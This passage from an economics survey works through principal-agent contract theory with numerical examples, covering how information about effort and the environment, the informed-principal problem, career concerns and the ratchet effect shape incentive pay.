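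Progress reports can transfer rent in the same way. In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) give the example of a teacher who sets a student a programming task with a presentation halfway through. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives him a 90% chance of passing the presentation. Without it, he fails. If he passes, the program will work. If he fails, it still has a 10% chance of working without further effort. A working program is worth 5 to the teacher. If she rewards only the finished program, the smallest bonus that motivates early effort is 2.22, which leaves her 2.53 on average and the student 0.22 after the cost of his effort. If she instead pays him 2 for passing the presentation and nothing for the program, the total gain is the same, but she gets all 2.75 of it and his average pay only covers his effort.

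The presentation helps her because it is evidence of what the student did earlier. Zhang and Fang prove that if a progress report shows only how promising the project is, the principal gains nothing by tying pay to it. She may still gain from such a report if the contract allows her to stop an unpromising project.

### More precision can reduce effort

In the pass/fail example, the agent either works or shirks, so a better check cannot change how hard he works once the principal has decided to pay for effort. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) allows for a range of efforts. The agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, and the best contract is like a stock option. It pays him any output above a threshold and nothing otherwise, so more effort earns him more only if output ends up above the threshold.

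Suppose an agent's effort gives an output of 1 plus luck, where luck is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3. If the threshold is 2, output exceeds it with probability 1/3. Halving the range of luck lowers that probability to 1/6, and his expected return on an extra unit of effort falls with it. With a threshold of 0, the same change raises the probability from 2/3 to 5/6. Reducing luck therefore makes extra effort more likely to pay when the target is easy, but less likely when the target is so hard that the agent needs good luck to reach it.

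For a given effort, greater precision always lowers the agent's expected pay, as in the pass/fail example, because an option is worth less when output varies less. But the principal may lose part of this saving if the agent also works less. Chaigneau and colleagues find that the agent does so when extra effort becomes burdensome so quickly that the principal settles for a low level of it, which leaves the threshold high relative to what the agent is likely to produce. Better measurement may therefore be worth less where the incentive problem is severe. In the linear benchmark, it always increases effort because it raises the best share to give the agent, who is paid for every unit of output.

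### When the agent chooses the measure

Agents sometimes have a say in how the principal measures their work. Professional footballers negotiate which achievements earn them a bonus, and executives may influence the targets in their pay plans. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) studies an agent with limited liability who picks the measure before the principal offers a contract. He picks one that is informative but imperfect, because a perfect measure would leave him no rent and the principal would pay him nothing if the measure were useless.

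Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds. It always succeeds if the agent works, at a cost to him of 0.2, and it succeeds 40% of the time if he shirks. If the principal can see whether it succeeded, she pays a bonus of 0.33 for success and earns 0.67, and his rent is 0.13. Suppose instead that the agent chooses a measure that passes every success and 44% of failures. He would then pass two thirds of the time if he shirked, so the principal must pay a bonus of 0.6 to make him work. She earns 0.4, the same as if she paid nothing and let him shirk, and he earns the whole gain from his effort, which is also 0.4. If he made the measure any more lenient, she would stop paying for effort.

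The total is 0.8 under both measures, because the agent works in both cases. Mahzoon and colleagues show that the agent never needs more than two grades to get his best outcome, which may help explain why real bonus schemes are often coarse. They also identify conditions under which an agent who chooses the measure takes the whole gain and still works efficiently. This result complicates legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried's complaint that executives negotiate their pay at shareholders' expense, since such negotiation can cost shareholders money without reducing what the company produces.

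*Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting in which a third party, such as a regulator, decides what the principal observes about effort. It proves that the regulator can achieve any division of the surplus from an action, as long as the agent gets at least zero and the principal gets at least what she could earn by paying for the cheapest action. In the project example, the regulator could give the principal anything from 0.4 to 0.8 by changing only the measure, and the agent would work every time.

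## Theory: an agent who knows the environment better than the principal

An agent often knows more than the principal about the environment, as well as about his own effort, because he is on the spot when he decides how hard to work. His knowledge of the state of the environment, θ, can help or hurt her, depending mainly on whether θ affects what extra effort produces and whether he learns θ before he signs the contract. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that both parties are risk-neutral, effort a costs the agent a²/2, and his outside option is worth zero.

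### Whether knowing θ changes effort

Suppose a fruit picker keeps half of what he picks. The crop θ is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and the outcome is θ times his effort. If he doesn't know θ, he expects each unit of effort to earn him 0.5, so he exerts 0.5 units. On average, the outcome is then 0.5, the principal gets 0.25, and the picker gets 0.125 after the cost of his effort.

If the agent can inspect the trees before starting, he supplies effort of 0.25 when the crop is thin and 0.75 when it is heavy. His effort still averages 0.5, but he works harder when effort yields more, so the outcome averages 0.625. The principal now gets 0.3125 and the agent gets 0.156, a gain of 25% for each. Whatever the agent's share, the percentage gain equals the variance of θ divided by the square of its mean, so knowing the crop is worth more when crops vary more.

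Suppose a salesman gets some orders, θ, without effort and wins others through effort a, so the outcome is a + θ. If he is paid a share α of the outcome, one more unit of effort earns him α whatever the value of θ. He therefore supplies an effort of α whether or not he knows θ, which is a likely reason the length of the agent's memory makes no difference in simulations of such contracts.

The salesman's knowledge is useless to him only because his commission rate is constant. If he earned a bonus for reaching a target, he could relax if he learned that incoming orders would be enough to reach it, or give up if he learned that they would be too few.

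### Learning θ before or after signing

Suppose the salesman's θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the principal may use any pay schedule based on the outcome. If he learns θ only after signing, she can sell him the job for a fee of 1 and let him keep all the sales. He then chooses an effort of 1, which is the first best. Sales average 1.5 and effort costs 0.5, so he breaks even on average and she gets the whole surplus of 1. He loses 0.5 in a bad market and gains 0.5 in a good one, but he has already signed when he learns which it is. She would earn the same if he never learned θ.

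If he learns θ before signing, he refuses that contract in a bad market. To get sales of 1 when θ is 0, she would have to pay 0.5, which just covers his effort. He could make those sales without working when θ is 1, so she would have to leave him a surplus of 0.5 in a good market too. She does best by asking for less in the bad market, paying 0.125 for sales of 0.5 and 0.625 for sales of 2. In the bad market he works half as hard as in the first best and breaks even. In the good market he supplies the full effort and keeps 0.125, which he could also get by idling and handing over sales of only 0.5. She earns 0.875 on average and he earns 0.0625, so the total falls from 1 to 0.9375.

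This calculation assumes that the agent can hide or turn away sales. If he couldn't, the principal could ask for sales of slightly less than 1 in the bad market. He would exceed that figure in the good market even without working, so she would recover almost the whole surplus. The calculation also applies to an agent who learns θ after signing but can quit without penalty, since he too must at least break even in each market.

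The picker is different because his knowledge improves his effort. If he knows nothing about the crop, the principal can sell him the job for 0.5. If he learns the crop before signing and she chooses the best pay schedule, she earns about 0.596. She has to leave him a small rent, but his better-directed effort brings in more than enough to cover it.

| Job and contract | He doesn't know θ | He learns θ after signing | He learns θ before signing |
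|---|---|---|---|
| Picker, half share | 0.25 / 0.125 | 0.3125 / 0.156 | 0.3125 / 0.156 |
| Salesman, half share | 0.5 / 0.375 | 0.5 / 0.375 | 0.5 / 0.375 |
| Picker, any contract | 0.5 / 0 | 0.625 / 0 | 0.596 / 0.016 |
| Salesman, any contract | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.875 / 0.0625 |

Each cell gives the principal's average payoff, then the agent's. Timing makes no difference under a half share, because a contract that never charges the agent anything is worth accepting in every environment.

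### When knowledge helps the agent to shirk

In these examples, what the agent learns after signing never hurts the principal, but a risk-neutral agent who can pay a fee is the easiest kind to motivate. *Communication in Agencies* (Christensen, 1981) showed that giving the agent more private information does not always make the two parties better off, because he may use it to shirk.

Limited liability is enough to cause the principal a loss. Suppose the agent either works, at a cost of 1, or idles. The outcome is one unit if he works, plus another unit if the market is good, which happens half the time. Each unit is worth 3 to the principal, and she cannot fine him. If he doesn't know the market, she can pay him 2 for an outcome of two units and nothing otherwise. His expected pay from working is then 1, which just covers his effort, and she earns 3.5 on average.

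If the agent learns the state of the market after signing, he will work under this contract in a good market but not in a bad one, where he cannot reach two units. To make him work in both, the principal has to pay 1 for one unit and 2 for two. He works as much as before, but his average pay rises from 1 to 1.5. She earns 3 and he earns 0.5, so his gain equals her loss.

Sobel (1993), in *Information Control in the Principal-Agent Problem*, compared the principal's payoff when the agent learns the state before acting with her payoff when he learns it afterwards. If only two outcomes are possible, she typically prefers the informed agent, whether he learns the state before or after contracting. This result fails with more than two outcomes, as in the example of the two markets.

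A simple example shows why the principal can do better with an informed agent when a project can only succeed or fail. Suppose a third of projects succeed without effort, a third succeed only with effort, and a third fail regardless. Success is worth 12 to the principal, effort costs the agent 1, and the principal cannot fine the agent. If he can't tell which kind of project he has, effort raises his chance of success by only a third, so she must offer a bonus of 3 to make him work. On average, she pays 2 and keeps 6, and he has 1 left after the cost of effort.

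An informed agent works only on the projects that need his effort, so a bonus of 1 is enough to motivate him. The projects succeed as often as before, but the principal pays 0.67 on average and keeps 7.33. The agent works a third as often and is left with 0.33. His knowledge makes him worse off because the principal lowers the bonus in response. If he learned in secret and she still offered the bonus of 3, he would be left with 1.67.

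### Letting the agent report

The principal may be able to use what the agent knows if the contract lets the agent report it. Accountants study this as participative budgeting, in which a manager tells the owner about local costs or demand, and the report affects both the production plan and the manager's pay. The danger is budgetary slack, in which the manager reports conditions as worse than they are to get an easier target.

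Baiman and Evans (1983) and Penno (1984) proved that participative budgeting can still leave both sides better off. Summarising this result in *Budgeting Research*, Covaleski, Evans and colleagues (2007) write that contracts that use the manager's report can improve on every contract that ignores it. They add that reporting has no value when the manager knows nothing the owner doesn't. They say the same of a risk-neutral manager with enough money to fund production, because the owner does better by leasing him the operation.

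Suppose a workshop manager finds out after taking the job whether each order can be completed, and half can. A completed order is worth 8 to the owner, the materials cost her 3, and his effort costs him 1. If he can't tell her which orders can be completed, she buys materials for every order and pays him a bonus of 1 for each one he completes. She earns 0.5 per order on average, and he breaks even.

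Suppose she now pays him 0.25 for declaring an order impossible and 1.25 for completing one. He has no reason to lie, because completing a possible order also leaves him with 0.25. She stops buying materials for impossible orders and earns 1.75, and he earns 0.25. If he could afford the materials, she could lease him the workshop for 2 and would not need his reports.

The payment for bad news is an example of what Roger Myerson called the revelation principle. If the manager would gain by lying under a contract, the owner can get the same result honestly by promising him whatever he would have gained from the lie. She still has to pay for his honesty, but theorists can limit their search to contracts under which he tells the truth.

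The principal sometimes learns nothing more by asking the agent for a report. The informed salesman, for instance, already reveals the state of the market when he chooses between sales of 0.5 and 2. In *Value of Communication in Agencies*, Melumad and Reichelstein (1989) asked whether the principal gains by offering a menu of contracts to an agent who is informed before contracting. Under some conditions, a single contract does as well, because the menu must lead each type of agent to pick the contract meant for him, and this requirement is too restrictive. In other cases, a menu lets the principal provide more efficient incentives.

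The principal can also influence how much the agent knows, as a firm does when it decides which cost reports its managers receive. In *The Value of Private Pre-Decision Information in a Principal-Agent Context*, Baiman and Sivaramakrishnan (1991) model this choice and look for conditions under which the principal benefits from improving the agent's private information before he acts.

### Paying for output when the agent knows what to do

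In the linear benchmark, the best share falls as the environment becomes more variable. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) found little support for this in published studies. Of eleven studies of executives and other employees with stock options, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones, and five found no relation. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept a larger share where risk was higher.

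Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects whether the principal knows what the agent should be doing. He describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions, checks that the project manager carries them out, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the manager there and ties his pay to the project's profit.

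In the model, the agent can work on one of several tasks. Output is his effort plus the task's return, as in the salesman's job. He knows the returns and the principal doesn't, and here his knowledge matters because he can use it to choose the task. He also gets a small private benefit B from one of the tasks, and the principal doesn't know which. If he had no favourite, she could pay him for his effort and let him choose freely. But he has one, and would choose it whenever his pay didn't depend on output.

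Her options are to pay for effort, with or without telling him which task to do, or to let him choose and pay for output. Paying for output costs her an extra amount M, which stands for any drawback of using output measures. Suppose there are two tasks, and their returns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The better of the two has an expected return of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, so paying for output is better when

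σ/√π > M + B/2.

The B/2 appears because an agent paid for output gives up his favourite task half the time. If M is 0.5 and B is negligible, the principal should pay for output once σ exceeds 0.89. With three tasks, the threshold falls to 0.59 because the best task has a higher expected return. Prendergast concludes that complex jobs are more likely to have output pay, provided there is a good overall measure of performance. If the principal already knows that one task is better whatever happens, the agent's knowledge has no value and she should assign that task.

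The case for output pay is weaker, but still exists, if the agent can recommend tasks to the principal. Prendergast considers an example with three tasks and an agent who is paid for effort. He supposes that the agent names two tasks, his favourite and the one that is best for the principal, and that she picks one of them at random. The agent has no reason to lie about the best task, because he is indifferent among all the tasks except his favourite. The principal therefore gets the best task at least half the time without paying for output, so returns have to vary more before output pay is worth its extra cost.

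In Prendergast's model, the agent signs before he learns the returns, so the principal can reduce his salary by the amount he expects to gain from his freedom. She therefore keeps the benefit of his knowledge, as she did with the picker who learned about the crop after signing.

Prendergast leaves out the agent's dislike of risk. Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, includes it in a model where pay can depend on both a measure of the agent's actions and a measure of output. Paying for his actions exposes him to the least risk, but only output pay encourages him to use his knowledge efficiently. Raith finds that using both is generally best.

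If the principal could see the picker's effort and paid him 1 per unit, the picker would supply an effort of 1 whatever the crop, and the surplus would be 0.5. His pay would carry no risk, but he would have no reason to use what he knew about the trees. If he paid the principal a fixed fee and kept the whole crop, he would vary his effort with the crop and the surplus would be 0.625. So if he were risk-averse and the extra risk cost him more than 0.125, paying for effort would be the better of these two contracts.

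Output pay also requires a measure that the agent cannot easily manipulate. Prendergast gives the example of a surgeon paid according to mortality rates, who can improve his figures by avoiding risky patients. Colleagues would notice this with appendectomies but might not with experimental surgery. If manipulation becomes much easier as uncertainty grows, the prediction reverses, and the principal should pay for output in stable settings and for effort in uncertain ones. *Private Predecision Information, Performance Measure Congruity, and the Value of Delegation* (2000) examines the same danger with linear contracts. An agent's private information also helps him game imperfect performance measures, and this can outweigh the benefits of letting him decide.

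### Whether the agent will find out

An agent may have to spend time or money to learn about the environment. With a half share, the picker gains 0.031 from knowing the crop, and the principal gains 0.0625. If an inspection costs 0.05, the picker will not pay for it, although the two of them together would gain 0.094. If he kept the whole crop and paid a fixed fee, he would receive the inspection's full value to both of them, 0.125, and he would inspect. Szalay similarly reports from research on procurement that a buyer who wants a well-informed seller should offer high-powered incentives, meaning pay that depends strongly on results.

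High-powered incentives can also lead an agent to investigate too early. Suppose the principal offers the salesman his job for a fee of 1, and he can study the market before answering. He will accept only if the market is good, which gives him 0.25 on average and the principal 0.5 instead of 1. He would therefore pay up to 0.25 for research that lowers the total surplus from 1 to 0.75. The principal wants him to study the market only after he has signed.

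### Whether he will share what he knows

The salesman who learns θ before signing would not willingly reveal it to the principal, because his rent depends on her ignorance. Velicheti and colleagues study when an informed agent does want to share. In their model the principal sees the agent's action, so only the state is hidden from her. The agent commits to a rule for what he will tell her about the state before he learns it, so he cannot later decide to speak only when the news suits him. She hears his message before she commits to how she will react.

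His best rule for what to tell her depends on how his expected cost varies with her belief about the state. In one example, his cost is 3 when she is certain of the state and 2.5 when she thinks both states equally likely. Any message would spread out her possible beliefs, which on average raises his cost or leaves it unchanged, so he does best to tell her nothing. In another example, he tells her nothing if the first state is less likely than the second, and everything if it is more likely.

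In the second example, where the first state has probability 3/4, the principal's cost is 1 if the agent tells her the state. If she pays for her own research instead, her cost is 1.88 in the case calculated, even when she chooses the best precision for the price. She should therefore find out whether the agent is willing to tell her before she pays to investigate.

Velicheti and colleagues also study a problem in which the principal's action u and the agent's action v should together match a need θ, and both parties dislike a mismatch. The agent's cost also includes v², and the principal's includes 2u² + βv², so β measures how much she minds his exertion. Her reactions must follow a linear rule, and his messages must be θ plus normally distributed noise. Under these limits, he reveals either everything or nothing. Their formula implies that he reveals θ when β is above √3 − 1, or about 0.73.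 If β is 1, she counts his exertion as heavily as he does, and once she knows θ she has him supply two fifths of θ. If β is 0.5, she would have him supply four sevenths if she knew θ, and he keeps it to himself. An agent can also disguise which actions are open to him, which matters most to a principal who has to learn by trying out contracts.

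## Theory: when better information hurts the principal

Information can hurt a principal who is able to ignore it only if her having it changes how the agent behaves, which it often does. The agent may read her offer for clues about what she knows, or expect her to act on what she finds, whatever she promised beforehand. If they work together for some time, he can also influence what she finds by changing how hard he works.

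### What the agent infers from the offer

In the earlier example, the risk-neutral salesman's sales equal his effort plus a market term θ, which is either 0 or 1. If neither party knows θ, the principal sells him the job for 1, he exerts effort of 1, and she takes the whole surplus. In a second case, she learns θ before she makes her offer, and he knows that she has. If he could see θ too, the job would be worth 1.5 to him in a good market and 0.5 in a bad one, and she would still earn 1 on average. But he has to rely on what she tells him, and she would like to charge him 1.5 in both markets.

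She can convince him that the market is good only with an offer that she would not make in a bad one. Let the contract consist of a fee and a share α of the sales. If she copied the good-market offer in a bad market and he believed her, she would earn

2α − α²/2.

An honest offer earns her 0.5 in a bad market, so she gains nothing by copying the good-market offer if his share α is at most 2 − √3, or about 0.27. In a good market she therefore keeps 73% of the sales and charges him a fee of only 0.30. This offer convinces him that the market is good because she would gain nothing by making it in a bad one. But his smaller share reduces his effort from 1 to 0.27 and her earnings from 1.5 to 1.23. Averaged over both markets, she earns 0.87, less than the 1 she would have earned without knowing the market. He breaks even in every case, so nobody gains what she loses. Guaranteeing him a minimum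 income would not avoid the loss if he could turn away orders to claim it.

Economists call this the informed-principal problem. Myerson (1983) showed that the principal never needs to reveal anything by her choice of offer, because she can make the same offer whatever she knows and pick the exact terms later. The difficulty remains because the agent still has to trust her to pick honestly. In Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1990 article, the principal's information, such as what she will do with the finished work, affects only her own payoff, and the agent's ignorance of it doesn't harm her. In their 1992 article, the information also matters to the agent, as the state of the market matters to the salesman, and a principal with good news may have to distort the contract to prove it. Paul Beaudry (1994) added hidden effort and showed why such a principal may leave the agent a rent. Hector Chade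 and Randy Silvers (2002) found that she can even be worse off with a more informative technology.

Unlike the salesman's principal, who has good news that she struggles to prove, the principal in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, 2003) reveals bad news by offering a large bonus. In the earlier example, the task costs the agent 1 or 3, with equal chance, and is worth 6 to the principal, but now she knows the cost and he is unsure of it. He inspects the task first, and if it is hard, he notices half the time. If she offers 1 for a hard task, he does it only when he hasn't noticed that it is hard, and she earns 2.5 on average. If she offers 3, he always does it and she earns 3. So she pays 3 for hard tasks and 1 for easy ones, and he can infer the difficulty from the bonus.

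An agent who inferred nothing from the offer would have put the chance of a hard task at one third and worked for 1.67. Once the principal has offered him 3, he knows that the task is hard and will never again do it for less. The bonus gets the work done today but leaves him less willing to do it without one. In this example, her knowledge still raises her average earnings from 3.25 to 4. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* concerns a single reward and its after-effects, and *Addiction to Rewards* applies the same approach to two periods with an agent who is unsure of his own ability. In both periods weaker agents are promised higher bonuses, whether or not the principal stays the same, so a high first bonus is a sign of low ability.

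### When the agent learns from his pay

An agent can learn from his pay even if the principal starts out knowing no more than he does. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2022) studies a firm and a risk-averse worker over two periods. Neither knows whether the worker has the ability for this particular job. The firm can see whether he works but cannot write effort into the contract, so it pays him a bonus for a good evaluation. He learns about the quality of his output only through his evaluation and pay.

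The following chances of a good result are the ones Ostrizek uses for his numerical work:

| | Worker shirks | Worker works |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High ability | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Effort makes much more difference if the worker is able. Suppose effort reduces his utility by 1 unit, and both sides initially think the two abilities are equally likely. Effort then raises the chance of a good result by 0.3 on average, so the bonus has to be worth 1/0.3, or 3.33, units of utility to him.

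Now suppose that the first evaluation is perfectly accurate. After a good result, the worker puts the chance that he is able at 0.75, and a bonus of 2.5 is enough to motivate him in the second period. After a bad result, he puts that chance at 0.125 and expects effort to help by only 0.15, so the bonus has to be 6.67. Good results occur 60% of the time, so the second bonus averages 4.17, compared with 3.33 if he had learned nothing, because the increase after a bad result outweighs the saving after a good one.

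Better information also helps the firm, because a firm that knows more about ability can separate it from effort and expose the worker to less needless risk. Ostrizek proves that the harm from discouragement outweighs this benefit if effort and ability are strong enough complements. In the second period, the firm has no later effort to worry about discouraging, so it wants the most accurate evaluation available, as Grossman and Hart's result implies. In the first period, under some conditions on the worker's attitude to risk, its best evaluation is what Ostrizek calls tough. It never rewards a bad result and sometimes fails to reward a good one, so a worker who misses the bonus can blame the strict evaluation as well as himself.

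If the firm withholds the bonus after a tenth of good results, for instance, a worker who misses it still puts the chance that he is able at 0.21. The second bonus then averages 3.87 instead of 4.17, but the first bonus is less effective and has to rise from 3.33 to 3.70. For a worker who gets utility √(2w) from pay w, and a firm that gives both periods equal weight, the best compromise is to withhold the bonus after about 6% of good results.

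In Ostrizek's simulations of longer relationships, evaluations start vague and become more accurate toward the end. He suggests this fits law firms and investment banks, which are hard on new associates. Tough evaluations are also the best way to preserve overconfidence, which is profitable for the firm because an overconfident worker overrates what his effort can achieve. An underconfident worker should get either an accurate evaluation or a lenient one.

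These results all depend on how effort and ability combine. If effort helps all workers equally, the worker's learning costs the firm nothing, and the firm should evaluate him as accurately as it can. If effort helps less able workers much more, workers who are too sure of themselves are the expensive ones, and the firm should sometimes reward a bad result. In a later version, *Value by Design*, Ostrizek claims only that learning can raise future costs.

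### When the principal cannot promise to look away

Ostrizek's firm benefits from vagueness because it affects what the worker learns. A principal may also need vagueness because knowing more would change how she acts. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, argues that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives.

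Suppose half of all workers are able, and a worker doesn't know whether he is. His first project succeeds only if he is able and works on it. Working costs him 1, and success is worth 10 to the principal. She then decides whether to keep him for further work, which she can supervise. An able worker is worth more to her in that work than a new recruit of unknown ability. Keeping the job is worth 4 to him.

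If the principal sees only whether the project succeeded, she concludes from a failure that the worker is not able and dismisses him. He keeps the job half the time if he works, which leaves him 1 after the cost of effort, and he gets nothing if he shirks. So he works, and she earns 5 on average from the project.

Now suppose she can find out for free why a project failed. If she discovers that an able worker didn't try, she would still rather keep him than hire a stranger. He therefore keeps the job if he is able, whether or not he works, so he stops working. His average payoff rises from 1 to 2, while her income from the project falls from 5 to 0. Her choice of staff doesn't improve, because she could already tell which workers were able from whether their projects succeeded. Announcing that she will dismiss everyone who fails doesn't help, because he knows she will still want to keep him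 if he turns out to be able.

Better information makes the principal too lenient in Crémer's model, but too tough in Zhu's *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (2018). In Zhu's model, she monitors the agent privately, and his contract depends on reports that nobody else can verify. New information may reveal little about whether he worked but still respond strongly to small changes in his effort. She would be tempted to use it to get more effort out of him, and he would not sign a contract that let her do so. Zhu finds that adding such information to a monitoring system that works well can leave the agent supplying no effort under the best contract.

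*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) adds a distinction between observing what an agent does and observing what comes of it. It considers an expert who cares only about his reputation and whose pay does not depend on his performance. Prat's main example can be restated in terms of an adviser who predicts either a boom or a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely, as are good and bad advisers. A good adviser always recognises a coming boom but can only guess when a slump is coming. A bad adviser always guesses. The adviser doesn't know which kind he is.

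Suppose the client sees only whether the adviser's advice turned out right. An adviser who follows his own judgement is right with probability 5/8. The client then puts the chance that the adviser is good at 3/5 if the advice was right and 1/3 if it was wrong, so the adviser wants to be right and has reason to follow his own judgement.

If the client also sees the advice, she can draw finer conclusions. Were the adviser to go on following his judgement, her estimate of the chance that he is good would be:

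| | A boom follows | A slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| He predicted a boom | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He predicted a slump | 0 | 1/2 |

Predicting a boom never makes an adviser look worse than predicting a slump, and it makes him look better if the boom arrives. An adviser who expects a slump will therefore still predict a boom. When every adviser does this, the advice is right only half the time and the client learns nothing about which advisers are good. In Crémer's argument, by contrast, closer observation at least helps the principal judge ability.

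Prat gives an exact condition for this. The client should avoid seeing the advice if one of the adviser's private opinions is much better evidence of talent than the other. In the example, the client would gain from seeing the advice if good advisers mistook a slump for a boom at most a quarter of the time, instead of half, because an adviser who expected a slump would then risk too much by predicting a boom.

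A principal who sees results can more safely see actions too, because the fear of being wrong keeps the adviser honest. Prat notes that open-government laws in more than thirty countries allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding, and that Sweden releases working papers only after carrying out the decision. Professionals question American pension fund managers closely about their strategies, while the public judges mutual funds mostly by their returns. Prat cites evidence that the pension funds earned less on their shares, which fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

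An agent who knows what the principal is watching can also manipulate it. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models a principal who decides when to end her relationship with an agent of unknown type, using a noisy performance measure that he can secretly inflate at a cost. In this model, too much transparency can inhibit her learning because it changes how much he inflates the measure. Performance often spikes shortly before she ends the relationship.

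### The ratchet effect

A principal who employs the same agent repeatedly will use early results to set later terms. If a worker handles a new machine easily, the principal will expect more from him next year. He can foresee this and hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, cite workplace studies from as early as 1931 that describe workers restricting output to influence what the firm believes.

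Most early theory assumed that the agent has private information from the start. Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled a regulator and a firm that knows how efficient it is. The regulator observes the firm's costs in the first period and can't commit to ignoring them in the second, for example because one administration cannot bind the next. An efficient firm that cuts costs therefore reveals its efficiency and can expect a tighter scheme later.

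Bhaskar and Mailath show that the agent can exploit the same weakness without knowing anything special at the outset. In their model neither side knows whether the job is easy or hard. The principal offers a new contract each period and the agent, who is risk-averse, may leave. She can't see his effort, and a bad result could mean either that the job is hard or that he shirked. One of their examples uses these chances of a good result:

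| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Agent shirks | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In a two-period example, effort costs the agent 1 unit of utility, the outside option is worth zero, and the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. In the second period, effort raises the chance of a good result by 25 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth 4 to induce effort. The principal then sets base pay so that she expects the agent to just break even. The easier she thinks the job is, the more often she expects to pay the bonus, and the less base pay she offers. If the agent believes the job is easy with probability π and the principal believes it is easy with probability μ, the agent therefore earns a rent of π − μ.

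On the assumption that he worked in the first period, the principal revises her estimate of the chance that the job is easy. An agent who shirked knows better how to interpret the result:

| First result | Principal's estimate | Estimate of an agent who shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Bad | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Either way, the agent is more optimistic than the principal by 1/15, or 0.067. Because she thinks the job is harder than he does, she offers him easier terms, which give him a rent of 0.067. To make him work in the first period, she has to compensate him for giving up this rent as well as for his effort, which raises the first bonus from 4 to 4.27. He then works, so she isn't misled and he earns no rent. But the bigger bonus puts more risk on him, and she has to pay him for bearing it.

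The extra 0.27 looks negligible, and one might expect it to stay that way in a longer relationship, because both sides eventually find out how hard the job is and a single early deception wears off. Bhaskar and Mailath prove the opposite. With T periods and the numbers above, the future rent from shirking in the first period is (T − 1)/15. The first bonus therefore has to be

4 + 4(T − 1)/15,

which has doubled to 8 by the time T reaches 16.

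This happens because a larger bonus in one period requires a larger bonus in the period before. A false belief is worth more to the agent when the next period's bonus is larger, because he and the principal then disagree about a larger expected payment. Because of the last period's rent, the principal must raise the bonus in the period before, which makes shirking more tempting in the period before that, and so on back to the start. To isolate this effect, Bhaskar and Mailath worked out a case in which the principal, after the first period, offers only the bonus that would suffice in a single period. The agent's total gain from one early deception then stays bounded however long the relationship lasts.

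In general, they prove that the rent from shirking grows at least in proportion to the time remaining, provided that a better job affects results in much the same way as greater effort does. The expected first-period wage bill grows at least as fast, and exponentially if the agent has logarithmic utility. In a long enough relationship, demanding effort in every period is never worthwhile for the principal. For any given number of periods, however, it is worthwhile if both sides are already almost certain how hard the job is, because the agent can then do little to manipulate beliefs.

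The best pattern of effort is hard to describe even in small examples. Bhaskar and Mailath calculated it for the probabilities above, with logarithmic utility and a new principal each period who cares only about her own profit. If the first principal believes the job is easy with probability 0.65, she pays for effort when there are one, two or four periods in total, but not when there are three or five. An agent gains from a false belief only in periods when someone pays him to work, so effort costs less today if no one will pay for it in some later periods.

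The agent in these examples can only work or shirk. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, lets him choose any level of effort and finds a further problem. A bonus steep enough to stop him from working too little also tempts him to work too much. If he overworks, the principal thinks the job is easy and offers poor terms next time, but he can then leave. She therefore can't get him to choose any intermediate level of effort in the first period.

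The ratchet effect doesn't always badly hurt a principal who cannot commit to future contracts. In Acharya and Ortner's *Progressive Learning* (2017), the agent has private information and productivity is subject to shocks. These shocks can let the principal learn the agent's information gradually and earn more as she does. In some cases she reaches her first-best payoff in the long run, which earlier work on the ratchet effect gave little reason to expect.

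### Why learning about ability can raise effort

Holmström reached almost the opposite conclusion about learning in his work on career concerns, first published in 1982 and reissued in 1999 as *Managerial Incentive Problems*. In this model, the agent's general talent is unknown and nobody pays him a bonus. Other employers bid for him based on his past results, so he works hard early on to look talented.

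Suppose a worker's output is the sum of his talent, effort and luck, where talent and luck are normally distributed and effort a gives him disutility a²/2. He works for two periods, and his second wage equals his expected talent. If talent and luck have equal variance, employers attribute half of any unexpected output to talent. An extra unit of output in the first period therefore raises his second wage by 1/2, so he chooses an effort of 1/2 in that period even without an incentive contract. Employers expect this effort and subtract it when they estimate his talent, so if he worked less, they would think him less talented.

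Better information can help or hurt in this setting. If luck affects output less, so that it varies only a third as much as talent, employers attribute three quarters of a surprise to talent and the agent's effort rises to 0.75. If employers already know the agent well, so that his talent is only a third as uncertain as luck, they attribute a quarter to talent and his effort falls to 0.25. For the same reason, career concerns motivate people most at the start of their careers and fade as their record grows. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Tirole (1999) gave examples in which an agent works harder if employers see only a coarse summary of his performance.

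Good results raise the agent's future pay in Holmström's model and reduce it in Bhaskar and Mailath's. The difference lies in what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose, in the two-period example above, that evidence of an easy job is partly evidence of an able agent, and that his outside option would rise by Λ if everyone became certain of it. Shirking lowers the principal's estimate by 1/15 on average. That gains him 1/15 in easier terms but costs him Λ/15 in outside offers, so the first bonus has to be worth

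4 + 4(1 − Λ)/15.

If Λ is below 1, the ratchet effect dominates and the principal has to pay the agent extra. If Λ is above 1, the agent's concern for his career provides some of the motivation that the principal would otherwise have to provide. Skills that are useful to only one employer therefore make the ratchet problem worse.

### Commitments that restore the value of information

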